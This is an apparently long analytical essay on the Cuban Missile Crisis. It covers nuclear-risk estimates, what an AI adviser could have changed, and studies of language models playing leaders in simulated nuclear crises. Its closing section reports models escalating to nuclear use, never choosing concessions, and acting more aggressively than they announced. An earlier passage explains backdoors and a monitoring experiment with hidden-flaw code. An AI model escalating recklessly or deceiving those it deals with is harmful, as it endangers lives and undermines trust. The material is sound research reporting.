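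The hotline sped up messages between Washington and Moscow but could not make them honest. Had it existed in September 1962, the Soviets could still have used it to send false assurances about offensive weapons, and on 25 October Khrushchev would still have had good reason not to tell Kennedy what he would settle for. Nor could it make a promise binding or convince Castro that an American pledge was worth having, and it gave neither government a quicker way to reach its own submarines.

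## How close was nuclear war, and how much can one crisis prove?

The people who lived through the missile crisis never agreed on how close it came to nuclear war. Their estimates run from almost no risk to an even chance, partly because they were estimating different events.

### What the estimates measured

The best-known figure comes from Theodore Sorensen, who wrote in 1965 that President Kennedy had put the odds of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Wilson (2013), in *Ward Wilson Wednesdays Part 2*, a critique of nuclear deterrence, notes that Kennedy said this after the crisis and spoke of war, not nuclear war. Graham Allison also uses the figure as the chance of "escalation to war" in Foreign Affairs' *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50*. But Thomas Blanton of the National Security Archive gave one in three as Kennedy's odds of nuclear war, and the Harvard Gazette (2007)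 credited the whole range to historians judging in hindsight.

McGeorge Bundy guessed that the chance of nuclear war was one in 100. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, presented this estimate alongside others and added his own. Hellman, a Stanford professor who campaigns against reliance on nuclear weapons, thinks humanity would have little chance of surviving ten crises as severe as this one.

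| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas Dillon | No "real risk" | A nuclear exchange |
| McGeorge Bundy | 1 in 100 | Nuclear war |
| Martin Hellman | More than 1 in 10 | Full-scale nuclear war |
| John F. Kennedy | Between 1 in 3 and even | War with the Soviet Union |
| Robert McNamara, in later life | Almost certain | Nuclear war, if the United States had attacked and invaded Cuba |

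Kennedy and Bundy could both have been right if only about one war in thirty over Cuba would have turned nuclear. But Kennedy's reply to General Shoup about tactical nuclear weapons shows he did not believe this. Bundy probably thought war was much less likely than Kennedy did.

Hellman warns that participants sometimes had reasons to play the danger down and sometimes to exaggerate it. Sorensen's figure made Kennedy's success look greater. Dillon and Bundy had both favoured an air strike at some point that October, and a high estimate would have made them look reckless. Still, Bundy did not find his own figure reassuring, writing that "the risk can be very small indeed and still much too large for comfort". The Harvard Gazette puts the likely deaths at 100 million, so a 1 percent chance of that outcome amounts to a million expected deaths.

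In 1986 McNamara recalled fearing that he might not live to see another Saturday night. He later learned about the tactical warheads, and in an interview published by the National Security Archive he said of the risks, "We underestimated them." He thought an invasion would almost surely have led to nuclear war, but believed Kennedy would have resisted advisers who pressed him to invade.

Allison's claim that nothing learned since 1962 makes war look less likely than Kennedy estimated is doubtful. The tactical warheads made it more likely that a war would have turned nuclear, but they had less bearing on whether one would have started. Evidence from Moscow that by 25 October Khrushchev was willing to withdraw the missiles from Cuba makes a deliberate war look less likely than it did to Kennedy, who did not know this.

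### Why it ended peacefully

Early accounts by Kennedy's circle credited the outcome to skilled management. The tapes partly support this, since they record him moving from bombing to a quarantine. McNamara still called it the "best-managed" crisis since the Second World War, and his reason was that Kennedy could consult officials who had spent their lives studying the Soviets. No one with comparable knowledge of Southeast Asia advised the government on Vietnam.

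Crisis managers deserve less credit for avoiding dangers they did not know about. Bernstein found that nobody in the ExComm dwelt on how likely a catastrophic error was. During the crisis the United States test-fired an intercontinental missile from California, which Soviet agents could have mistaken for the start of an attack. On 16 October the Kennedy brothers wanted new sabotage raids on Cuba, apparently without considering that the Cubans and Soviets might take them for the start of an invasion.

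Serhii Plokhy, quoted in The American Scholar, concludes that Kennedy and Khrushchev avoided nuclear war after "making almost every mistake conceivable". Radchenko and Zubok's evidence of careless Soviet planning supports his view of the Soviet side. Plokhy also argues that nobody stopped Khrushchev because of one-man rule, which let him act quickly and flexibly in a crisis but also allowed him "to create crises at will", in a passage quoted in The New Republic's *The Book That Stopped an Outbreak of Nuclear War*. The same power helped him retreat on 28 October without a long fight in the Presidium.

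Blundering explains how Kennedy and Khrushchev got into the crisis better than it explains how they got out. Plokhy attributes the way out to their shared fear of nuclear weapons. In *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994), the political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argued that fear of nuclear war led both leaders to make concessions, and that American threats had helped to provoke the crisis. There is good evidence that both men were afraid. Kennedy told a young woman with whom he was having an affair that he would rather his children were red than dead. According to Khrushchev's son, when Khrushchev heard that his officers had shot down the U-2, he raged that everything was already "hanging by a thread". In Blanton's account, the crisis ended because both men preferred to risk humiliation rather than nuclear war.

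Wilson objects that fear of nuclear war did not stop Kennedy from escalating in the first place. Kennedy later said that a nuclear power should not force its opponent to choose between humiliation and nuclear war. Most scholars assume he meant Khrushchev, but Wilson suggests he may have meant himself. Fear may still explain why both men settled, since it presumably grew as the danger became more vivid.

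Another explanation is luck, meaning that peace depended on things that no leader chose and that could easily have gone otherwise. "It was luck that prevented nuclear war," McNamara says in Morris's documentary *The Fog of War*, where he stresses that Kennedy, Khrushchev and Castro were all rational. The U-2 that strayed over Siberia was flying at 70,000 feet, and Soviet fighters could climb only to about 60,000. *One Step from Nuclear War* (Sherwin 2012) opens with an imagined history of the "Cuban Missile War", in which more than 200 million North Americans die. Elsewhere Sherwin attributes the escape to Vasili Arkhipov's chance posting to the submarine B-59 rather than another one.

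Sherwin's conclusion depends on several uncertain steps. Without Arkhipov, the captain would still have had to go through with the order, the crew to carry it out and the torpedo to work. Kennedy would then have had to respond in a way that led to a world war. Each step was possible, but all of them together were much less likely than any one alone. Bad luck also caused some of the danger. The northern lights led Maultsby's U-2 astray, and without them he would not have needed the good luck of flying higher than the fighters.

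The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas worries about the lessons people draw when they ignore luck. In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, he argues that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is itself dangerous and traces it to failures to learn from past crises.

### Was there much danger at all?

Voorhees, a Washington lawyer, argues in *The Silent Guns of Two Octobers* that the world did not come close to nuclear war. He sees the threats of 1962 as mostly posturing and says neither leader intended to start one. He compares the crisis with a standoff in Berlin in October 1961, when about sixty Soviet and American tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie. Kennedy and Khrushchev arranged a retreat within hours. He argues that in Cuba, too, they overruled advisers, ignored allies and settled almost as soon as they chose to.

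Voorhees's best evidence is that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev used the loss of Anderson's plane, the worst moment of the crisis, as an excuse for war. Voorhees also thinks the quarantine reassured the Kremlin, because Khrushchev and his colleagues had feared something worse.

Sheldon Stern, the historian of the White House recordings, reviewed Voorhees's *The Silent Guns of Two Octobers* for History News Network in 2020. He agrees that Kennedy would never have chosen nuclear war. He is less sure of Khrushchev, whose motives historians have to infer from his actions, his memoirs and the testimony of others. His main objection is that the leaders controlled much less than Voorhees supposes. At least one Soviet base commander secretly moved nuclear warheads to his missile site without permission from Moscow. Voorhees also presumes that the captain of B-59 knew about the American signalling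 procedure, but the submarine commanders denied knowing about it.

The journalist Andrew Cockburn, quoted by Voorhees's publisher, finds Voorhees's argument convincing but doubts that it will change the consensus among historians. Voorhees makes a strong case that neither leader would have ordered a nuclear attack out of the blue. His case is weaker where the first shot did not need a leader's order, since the leaders' shared determination to avoid war could help only after it was fired.

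Most of these interpretations can be true together. Poor judgment could have started the crisis, fear could have made both leaders want to end it, and Kennedy's management could have given Khrushchev an acceptable way out. Luck could have prevented the worst accidents in the meantime. Only Voorhees contradicts the others, because he thinks the chance of disaster was small throughout.

### Why one crisis is weak evidence

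Historians cannot settle the disagreement by counting nuclear wars, because the crisis did not produce one. They cannot easily count near misses either. Hellman contrasts a crisis with a cooling pump in a nuclear power plant, which an engineer can usually classify as working or broken. Crises vary in severity, and it is often hard to say which of two was more dangerous.

The crisis is also unusual, and historians study it for that reason. Hellman lists eleven other dangerous Cold War episodes, including a false alarm in 1979 that led to a 3 a.m. call to the president's national security adviser. He thinks none of them was as risky as Cuba, so a typical crisis is probably safer than this one. But a crisis that ended in nuclear war would have destroyed many of the archives and killed most of the people who could have studied it. Sherwin imagines a historian who survives such a war but has no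 reliable count of the dead in much of the world.

Hindsight distorts judgments of the crisis in two ways. Knowing that the missiles left peacefully can make that outcome seem inevitable. Stern quotes the historian Fredrik Logevall's warning against this "illusion of retrospective determinism", a phrase from the philosopher Henri Bergson. Knowing about the nuclear torpedoes and the warheads near Guantánamo can also make Kennedy's choices look more reckless than they were on the evidence he had. The sources add another bias, because many histories rely heavily on forty-three hours of White House tapes, which a report from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) calls "just one slice of a much larger story".

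Nobody can rerun October 1962 with a different officer on B-59 or a cloudier sky. Stern finds it almost inconceivable that a hundred repetitions would all end peacefully. He is probably right, but that means only that the risk was above zero. His claim would hold if one repetition in a hundred ended in nuclear war, which would match Bundy's guess, or if forty did, which would match Kennedy's.

### What one survival does to a belief

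Bayes's theorem is a rule for updating beliefs based on evidence. You first assign a probability to each possible explanation. You then multiply each probability by how likely the observed events would be if that explanation were true, and rescale the results so that they add up to 100 percent.

Suppose that a crisis as severe as the Cuban one leads to nuclear war 1 percent, 10 percent or 33 percent of the time, and that we initially consider these three rates equally likely. They roughly match the estimates of Bundy, Hellman and the lower end of Kennedy's range, if we treat Kennedy's figure as referring to nuclear war. The chances of avoiding nuclear war in one crisis are then 99, 90 and 67 percent, respectively.

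| Rate of nuclear war per crisis | Belief at the start | After surviving one crisis | After surviving ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 33 percent | 39 percent | 71 percent |
| 10 percent | 33 percent | 35 percent | 27 percent |
| 33 percent | 33 percent | 26 percent | 1 percent |

One peaceful ending barely changes our estimates, because peace was likely under all three rates. The average risk for the next such crisis falls only from about 15 percent to about 13 percent. We would learn much more from surviving ten crises, or from a single war, which would raise our belief in the highest rate from 33 to 75 percent.

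Besides the peaceful outcome, we know what happened during the crisis in 1962. Suppose an incident such as a plane being shot down without orders is twice as probable when the true rate is 10 percent as when it is 1 percent. One such incident would then be stronger evidence for the higher rate than the peaceful outcome is against it. The factor of two is invented, and an optimist could argue that the incidents show how many things can go wrong without causing a war.

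The same difficulty affects estimates of the yearly risk. Hellman rejects a rate of 10 percent a year because we would then have expected about six nuclear wars in sixty years, and the chance of having none would be about one in 400. He also rejects 0.1 percent a year, a rate at which we should expect to last about 1,000 years. He thinks we would face ten to twenty crises like Cuba in that time and probably not survive them all. He settles on roughly 1 percent.

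His first step is sound, but the second depends on his judgment of how dangerous Cuba was. The chance of sixty years without a nuclear war is 94 percent if the annual risk is 0.1 percent, and 55 percent if it is 1 percent. The peace therefore slightly favours the lower rate, and Hellman's reading of the near misses has to outweigh it. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds?*, also used Bayes's theorem. He considered three routes to nuclear war, through a crisis, an accident or a conventional war, and found that the probability of one during 66 years had been greater than 50 percent. This result could not come from the absence of war alone and depends on how he judged the dangerous episodes.

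In *The Fog of War*, McNamara concludes from Cuba that "the indefinite combination of human fallibility and nuclear weapons will destroy nations". If the risk stays at 1 percent a year, he is right, because the chance of avoiding nuclear war falls to about 37 percent after a century and keeps falling towards zero. But if the risk starts at 1 percent a year and halves every ten years, the chance of never having a nuclear war is about 82 percent. We cannot tell from one crisis whether the risk is falling.

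### What a single case can establish

A single case can show that something is possible. In October 1962, Soviet officers shot down a plane against orders while their leader was negotiating, and their government received a safety procedure but did not pass it on to its submarines. We do not know how often such failures would happen in another crisis, but planners can no longer assume that they won't.

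One crisis can also refute a claim that something never happens, such as the claim that a leader who understands the risk of nuclear war will never escalate a crisis. Wilson recalls a Harvard scholar telling him that Cuba proved that nuclear deterrence works, because the Soviets put missiles in, ran into the risk of nuclear war and took them out. A month later, it occurred to Wilson that Kennedy was a counterexample. By Wilson's count, the ExComm mentioned or alluded to nuclear war 60 times during its week of secret meetings, and Kennedy then imposed the quarantine and prepared an invasion.

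Wilson goes further and calls the crisis a failure of deterrence. This is only partly convincing, since fear of nuclear war helped keep Kennedy from bombing Cuba. A defender of deterrence can also argue more narrowly that this fear may not prevent a crisis but will always stop leaders from using nuclear weapons. The events of 1962 cannot refute that claim, because neither leader used them, and they cannot prove it either.

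## Where in 1962 could an AI adviser have improved the decisions?

One crisis cannot show how often better advice would prevent a war, but the record of 1962 is detailed enough for us to ask what an AI adviser could have added to particular decisions. People who want to build AI that improves judgment have mostly argued from other cases.

### What the advocates propose

Carl Shulman, who studies how advanced AI could change society, argued for AI advisers in the interview *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Shulman expects AI advisers to help most with questions that people now treat as matters of opinion, such as what a foreign leader intends. The best estimate may be that something is 70 percent likely, while people with a stake in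 the matter act as though it were certain or impossible. An adviser that kept to 70 percent would be a great improvement, even if it was often wrong.

Shulman's main example is COVID-19. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that local officials in Wuhan may have held back bad news to protect their careers. With an adviser that worked for the country as a whole, an official could have raised the alarm and pointed to its advice if anyone blamed him. The adviser could also have told Donald Trump, who wanted a vaccine before the 2020 election, which committees were going to delay it. It would not need to change a president's goals, because it would show him how a better policy would help him stay in office. A summary of the interview, *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*, adds that once such advice had a good record, ignoring it might look less like an honest mistake and more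 like false accounting.

Goldhaber's *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* focuses more on rivals, especially in a race to build superintelligent AI. He sets three conditions: people must trust the advisers, the advisers must have reliable ways of finding the truth, and different advisers must share enough of those methods for each party to trust the other's reasoning. In one of his scenarios, every government listens to such advisers and understands where each possible move would lead. He compares this to Cold War nuclear deterrence, where stability also required the rivals to understand their strategic situation.

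In *Imagining and building wise machines* (2026), the psychologists and computer scientists Johnson, Karimi and colleagues ask what good judgment consists of. They start from problems that calculation cannot settle, because the values at stake have no common scale or because nobody can put probabilities on the outcomes. Wise people cope by admitting what they do not know, imagining several ways events could unfold, seeking out other points of view and balancing conflicting interests. Current language models are weak at this and often invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance. Johnson and colleagues want to build these habits into AI, which they expect to support human wisdom rather than replace it, at least in the medium term.

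Simpler tools already exist. The Star's *Can AI broker peace?* (2026) reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, has built a "diplomatic second brain" that organises transcripts and speeches. The Belfer Center's *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025) describes systems that detect early signs of conflict and simulate negotiations. Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025) quotes Andrew Moore of the Center for a New American Security, who foresees bots that imitate Vladimir Putin or Xi Jinping so that diplomats can try out responses to a crisis.

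The adviser imagined here could help a leader in 1962 by forecasting the results of a decision, pointing out neglected options, challenging assumptions and searching for terms that both sides would accept. It is obedient, and it knows only what its own government knew at the time. Claims about the effects of its advice are conjectures based on the historical record, and nobody can test them.

### Khrushchev's choice in the spring

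In May 1962 Khrushchev was planning to hide dozens of missiles from American planes until they were ready, which for the last of them meant around New Year. An adviser could have shown him how the risk of discovery added up over the four months or so that the missiles would need to stay hidden. Even if the Americans had only a 20 percent chance each month of getting a clear photograph, the chance of the missiles staying hidden would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41 percent. If the monthly chance was 40 percent, it would be 13 percent. The figures are invented, but they show how a plan can look fairly safe in any one month and still probably fail.

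Mikoyan had already told Khrushchev much the same thing without the arithmetic, and Khrushchev had ended the discussion. He probably would not have taken it better from a machine. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* argues that psychology and organisational behaviour will shape how people use AI in nuclear matters more than the technology itself does. Shulman responds to such doubts by arguing that leaders want results and can have their own allies build or check the system. This argument has some force, because Khrushchev did want the operation to work, and his colleagues later used its failure against him.

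The adviser might have done more good by passing bad news to Khrushchev, since Malinovsky had silenced General Dementyev and the survey officers' warning apparently never got through. Shulman gives a similar account of Wuhan. If the officers' reports had gone into a system that Khrushchev consulted directly, he would have seen them well before the first missiles landed in September. But Malinovsky would probably have controlled what went into the system. Shulman himself worries that authoritarian governments will tune their AI for loyalty, and that their leaders will then "get high on their own supply".

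Good advice would not necessarily have stopped the operation either. In May, Khrushchev was asking how to hide the missiles, and an obedient adviser would have told him. It could have recommended nets in the colours of the Cuban countryside, and anti-aircraft defences that were working and under orders to fire on U-2s before the first missile arrived in Cuba. Kennedy might then have discovered a finished base in December. If Khrushchev had instead asked how to protect Cuba, the adviser could have recommended a public treaty and an open deployment of troops.

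### The American estimate of September

Two retired officers at the US Army's Command and General Staff College propose an AI "Chief Skeptic" in Small Wars Journal's *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (2026). It would use a method from a CIA text by Richards Heuer, in which an analyst lists several explanations and checks each piece of evidence against all of them. It would also refuse vague phrases such as "it's likely" and ask for a probability instead.

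This method suits September 1962, because the main evidence had two explanations. The Soviets might have sent SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles to defend Cuba, or, as McCone suspected, to keep American planes away from something else. Suppose the analysts had first given long-range missiles a 5 percent chance, and had thought such extensive defences three times as probable if those missiles were coming as if they were not. By Bayes's theorem, the chance rises to about 14 percent. These numbers are invented too, and the analysts could still have called the missiles unlikely at 14 percent. But a one-in-seven chance is a good reason to photograph western Cuba, and readers told only that the missiles were "unlikely" might not see the need.

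The advice would have had to reach the meeting of 10 September that chose the U-2 routes. Asking about medium-range missiles at that meeting could have helped more than a better estimate nine days later. The officials might not have acted on the advice. McCone could not persuade even his own agency, and Rusk, who was worried about losing another U-2, might have found a 14 percent chance too small to justify the flight.

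A simulated Khrushchev would probably have been less useful. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) evaluates an AI system that plays the opponent in a wargame about a NATO crisis in the Arctic. A similar system that learned Soviet behaviour from the record up to September 1962 would have found no case of Moscow stationing such missiles abroad, and might have repeated the analysts' mistake with more confidence. As Shulman notes, a forecaster can practise on the separate lives of millions of workers, but there is only one world history, with few independent examples of the largest events.

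Finding the missiles a few weeks sooner could have led to restraint or to an attack. None would have been ready to fire, so Kennedy would have had time to approach Khrushchev privately. But an air strike would also have been safer, and bombing was his first idea when he learned of the missiles.

### The Luna photograph

The adviser's job would have been easiest on 26 October, when Kennedy and the ExComm learned of the Luna launcher. An adviser could have told Kennedy at once that such an inaccurate rocket made little sense without a nuclear warhead. It could not have told him whether any warheads had reached Cuba, and it could not have discovered the FKRs.

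Kennedy would probably have listened to a warning that invading troops might face nuclear weapons, since it took a minute to explain and matched his fears. It would have given him another reason not to invade, though he hardly needed one. But if Admiral Dennison had asked the same system whether his troops might face nuclear weapons, the same accurate answer would have strengthened his own request for nuclear weapons. Whether advice leads to restraint can therefore depend on which official receives it, even within one government.

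### The air-strike debate

In the week before 22 October, Kennedy's advisers questioned one another hard but let several matters drop. An AI adviser that kept track of the whole discussion could have raised them again.

| Point that the ExComm neglected | Choice it favoured |
|---|---|
| A blockade would give the Soviets time to make more missiles ready to fire. | An immediate air strike |
| The Air Force had overstated how quickly the Soviets could move the missiles. | An air strike |
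| By 19 October the CIA thought two of the R-12 sites were already operational. | No air strike |
| Khrushchev might be trying to protect Cuba. | A pledge not to invade |
| Bohlen had proposed approaching Khrushchev privately first. | Secret diplomacy |

Three of the five points favour restraint and two favour bombing, and an honest adviser could not have left those two out. If Gibson is right about why the group settled on the blockade, a system that kept raising the blockade's worst drawback might have revived the air strike. Kennedy would have been a good listener that week, since he changed his mind on much the same facts. So the adviser would probably have improved his reasoning, but it is much less certain that it would have made war less likely.

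### The trade of 27 October

By the afternoon of 27 October, Kennedy wanted to trade the Jupiters, but most of his advisers did not. Their main objection was that NATO would lose faith in American promises. An AI adviser could have helped him test this by forecasting each ally's reaction separately. It could also have drafted several versions of the trade within minutes, but by the evening Kennedy had found two himself, the private assurance to Dobrynin and the proposal that the United Nations might put forward. Thompson supplied the most important forecast, that Khrushchev might settle for a pledge not to invade Cuba. Better advice could have saved some hours but would have changed little else.

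An adviser that guessed Khrushchev's terms correctly might also have led Kennedy to drive a harder bargain, and Khrushchev could then have held out for another day.

Shulman imagines AI advice that the public can also consult, so that a politician can cite it when he does something unpopular. That would have helped Kennedy defend a public trade. It would also have made the secret trade he chose harder to hide, because a hostile senator could have asked the same adviser why the Jupiters were leaving Turkey the following April, and the adviser might well have suggested a trade as the reason.

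### Would it have urged an attack?

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* argues that an AI system trained on the thinking of 1962 might have attacked Cuba. American officials regarded the Western Hemisphere as closed to hostile powers. No sensor could prove the island had no warheads, so the "cautious" course under that doctrine was to destroy the missiles before they were ready. In this account, peace depended on a president who had seen combat and watched his own government botch the Bay of Pigs.

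The Brookings article adds two cases from 1983. In September, a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, received a warning that five American missiles were on their way. He judged it false because he expected a real attack to be much larger. In November, the Soviets readied nuclear weapons because they feared that a NATO exercise called Able Archer was cover for an attack. An American general, Leonard Perroots, advised his superiors not to respond in kind. The article raises the concern that a machine would have followed the standard procedure both times.

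These are good reasons not to let a machine decide, which is the main concern of the Brookings article. The article also allows that AI can serve as a check on human thinking. As an adviser, such a system would have given Kennedy one more hawkish recommendation, and he overruled the others. But a president might find it harder to overrule a machine with an excellent record than to overrule General LeMay. "You can delegate work, but you cannot delegate accountability," Balakrishnan says in The Star, but a leader under pressure may be glad to share the blame. The Brookings article also overstates the consensus among Kennedy's advisers, many of whom had moved from the air strike to the blockade by 20 October. Petrov reached his conclusion by reasoning from known facts, which a well-designed adviser could do too.

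It is harder to know in advance which kind of adviser a government has. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that there is little data from nuclear crises, so a system that learned from other crises may miss or misread the signals. Shulman would test a forecaster by giving it data up to a certain year and asking it what happened next. That can show that it predicts elections and prices well, but a government would still have to guess whether it would do as well in a nuclear crisis. Researchers can also test current models in simulated crises, but only a real crisis would show conclusively which kind of adviser a government has.

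### Better means to the same ends

Advice can also make a leader more effective without making him less dangerous. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that the use of nuclear weapons will always come down to "decisions of politics and war". In Operation Mongoose, an obedient adviser could have planned better sabotage, but each success would have given Khrushchev another reason to defend Cuba.

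A defender of the proposal can answer that good advice would have warned Kennedy that Mongoose was helping to bring Soviet missiles to Cuba, and that he might then have cut it back. This reply is convincing for Kennedy, who did not want the missiles there, but it fails for Castro, who already knew what a nuclear war would do to Cuba.

Johnson and colleagues are more hopeful. They cite evidence that people who reason wisely care more about the common good, and suggest that wise AI might do the same. But they leave open whether someone could turn wise AI to malicious ends. An obedient AI system would also do little to restrain a leader, even if it cared about the common good, because it would give its opinion and then carry out the order.

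### Submarines and speed

Like the crew, an AI adviser aboard B-59 would not have had the surfacing procedure. But a system with access to military schedules could have helped earlier in the week. McNamara could have asked it to list every flight, test and exercise that the Soviets might mistake for an attack. The list would have included the air-sampling flights near the North Pole and the missile test in California, and he could have cancelled both. The system could also have reminded him to check whether Moscow had passed the surfacing procedure to its submarines.

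This is probably the clearest improvement an adviser could have made that October. The work is routine and requires little wisdom. McNamara would have welcomed it, since he cancelled the sampling flights as soon as he learned of them. It would also have been hard to use for coercion, because nobody gained anything from a spy plane straying over Siberia.

Speed is a more serious difficulty. The Belfer Center expects AI to compress reaction times over the next five years and to weaken any foreign service that lags behind. Kennedy thought he would have chosen less prudently if forced to act within 24 hours. An AI adviser could do a week of staff work in an hour, recovering some of the lost time. But it could not make the president absorb the results faster, and the shock of the first day may have needed several days to wear off.

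A leader who stops to take advice may also lose ground to one who does not. Shulman opposes a voluntary pause by AI companies partly because those least worried about the dangers would gain on the rest. Kennedy's gentle enforcement of the quarantine in October 1962 seems to have had a similar effect, encouraging Khrushchev to ask for the removal of the Jupiters. But Kennedy lost only some obsolete missiles that he wanted to remove anyway. He would have lost more if Khrushchev had used the extra days to finish the R-14 sites. Shulman is more favourable to a binding agreement among all the great powers, which would spare the careful side this disadvantage.

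### Advice to one side or to both

So far the adviser has worked for one government. Powell's auction in risk, with limits of 4 and 7 percent, shows why that may not be enough. Suppose that Khrushchev has the lower limit and that each leader holds out to his own limit unless he knows he will lose. If Kennedy's adviser works out Khrushchev's limit, Kennedy knows that he will win, but Khrushchev does not, so he holds out and the risk still reaches 4 percent. If Khrushchev's adviser works out Kennedy's limit instead, Khrushchev sees that he will lose and concedes at once. In this simplified version, the danger falls only when the less determined leader learns how determined the other one is. Better information for the more determined leader only makes him more confident, and it might tempt him to demand more.

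An adviser that both governments trusted could have used private information that neither government's own adviser could see. On 25 October each leader could have told it in confidence which settlements he would accept. It could then have announced that a deal was possible without revealing either leader's answer, perhaps in time to prevent the events of 27 October. Kennedy was looking for something like this when he let Rusk prepare a proposal for U Thant to present as his own.

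Khrushchev would still have had a reason to lie. If he expected the adviser to look for terms halfway between the two answers, he could get more by claiming to need the Jupiters removed. One solution is to put a single fixed proposal to both leaders, take a secret yes or no from each, and announce the result only if both say yes. If there is no second proposal, each does best by answering honestly, because a false no would lose him a deal he wanted and a false yes could commit him to one he did not. But if Khrushchev thought a better proposal might follow, he could refuse the first one and wait. The two governments would also have had to agree on which proposal to use, and they disagreed about that.

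They would also have had to trust the system. Shulman thinks this will be fairly easy once the technology is mature, because each side can then train its own AI and will have good reason to believe the systems if they agree. He compares this to scientists of different religions who all accept that the dinosaurs existed. Trust is much harder while one side is far ahead and unwilling to hand over its best system. The weaker side would also have to worry about a backdoor, a hidden instruction that makes an AI system change its behaviour when it receives a secret signal. Experts could not reliably find backdoors when Shulman gave the interview.

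He suggests that the weaker side could use its own AI to cross-examine the stronger one, because checking an argument is often easier than finding it. In an early experiment along these lines, Redwood Research had the language model GPT-4 write programs with hidden flaws, then tested ways to stop those programs from getting through. The methods made some progress but did not catch everything. Moscow would hardly have accepted such incomplete protection from an American machine in October 1962. Goldhaber has a related worry, that many groups will claim to have built a truthful AI and outsiders will struggle to tell which ones have.

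A shared adviser would have been no use to Khrushchev in May, because his plan depended on Washington not finding out. He could have asked it what Kennedy would do about missiles in Cuba, but the question itself might have revealed the plan. He would have been much more likely to consult it on 25 October, when the missiles were no longer a secret and he was looking for a way out. Castro would also have needed a say, because he rejected the settlement that Kennedy and Khrushchev both accepted, and his opposition prolonged the crisis for three weeks.

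## How do today's AI systems behave in simulated nuclear crises?

Nobody can know what an AI adviser would have told Kennedy or Khrushchev. Researchers have instead put language models into simulated crises and recorded their choices. In most of these experiments, the model plays a leader rather than advising one.

The worry that AI models might escalate a crisis began with two studies from 2024. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, each playing all eight countries in a simulated 14-day crisis. As Elbaum and Panter (2025) recount in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, all five were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons, with no predictable pattern. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with more than a hundred national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China.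 The models were sometimes more aggressive than the experts.

Rivera's group tested models including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, which developers have since replaced several times. Newer models also escalate, but how much depends heavily on how the experimenter sets up the question.

### Three models as national leaders

Payne (2026) ran the most elaborate of the newer experiments, reported in *AI Arms and Influence*. In 21 games, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers against each other. The powers resemble the United States and the Soviet Union of about 1960. President Alpha is young and Harvard-educated, with early setbacks abroad, while Premier Beta rose from humble origins and likes dramatic gestures.

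Each turn, both models assess the situation, predict the opponent's next move and announce an intention. Each then chooses an action, which need not match the announcement, without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions form a ladder from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, Payne gave each action at the nuclear level a 5 to 15 percent chance of landing one to three rungs higher than the model chose. The opponent sees only the result, much as Kennedy's advisers did when they learned about Anderson's plane.

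| Level reached, as a share of each model's appearances | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts, or higher | 100 percent | 100 percent | 93 percent |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons, or higher | 86 percent | 79 percent | 64 percent |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear attack, or higher | 64 percent | 29 percent | 36 percent |
| All-out nuclear war | 0 percent | 7 percent | 14 percent |

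These percentages are based on only 14 appearances per model, 12 in games against its rivals and two from playing both sides of a game against itself, so 7 percent is a single appearance. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but accidents twice pushed a lesser action to the top of the ladder. The row for tactical weapons may overstate how often a model fired anything, because it also counts actions on higher rungs, some of which are threats.

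Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions. No model chose one in any of the 21 games, even when it was losing. The most accommodating thing the models did was return to the starting position, which they chose about 7 percent of the time. A president who behaved like this in October 1962 would have refused both to pledge not to invade Cuba and to remove the Jupiters.

Payne finds this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". He suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules of the game probably explain part of the behavior. The side that escalates further in a turn takes territory, and a side that gains enough territory wins, so one side's gain is always the other's loss. Kennedy and Khrushchev could make a deal because Kennedy gave up little by promising not to invade Cuba and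 Khrushchev valued that promise highly, but the leaders in Payne's game had nothing similar to exchange.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed sharply when it faced a deadline. Without one, it lost all four of its games against the other models and seldom escalated to tactical nuclear use. With one, it won six of eight games and escalated to that level in every game. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the other story details, because he wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios. The result still matters for a crisis like Cuba, where the advisers expected the missiles to be ready to fire within days.

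The models also misled each other. Their actions matched their announcements about 70 percent of the time. Claude's matched 84 percent of the time at low stakes, but in the middle of the escalation ladder its actions went further than its announcements 70 percent of the time. A president might welcome deception of a rival, but Payne did not test whether a model would deceive the person it was working for.

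### Eight models as advisers

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, came closer to testing an adviser. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action to a named country in 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. In about half the scenarios, which concerned escalation, the model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. They put every question to every model five times, shuffling the options each time, and collected about 380,000 answers.

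Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

Payne and Jensen's group both tested GPT-5.2, and their results look very different. Part of the gap arises because Payne's figures count any game with at least one nuclear action. If a model had a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, it would do so at least once in about a third of 20-turn games. That is about half the 64 percent Payne recorded for GPT-5.2. The rest presumably comes from the deadlines, the rules and an opponent that keeps escalating.

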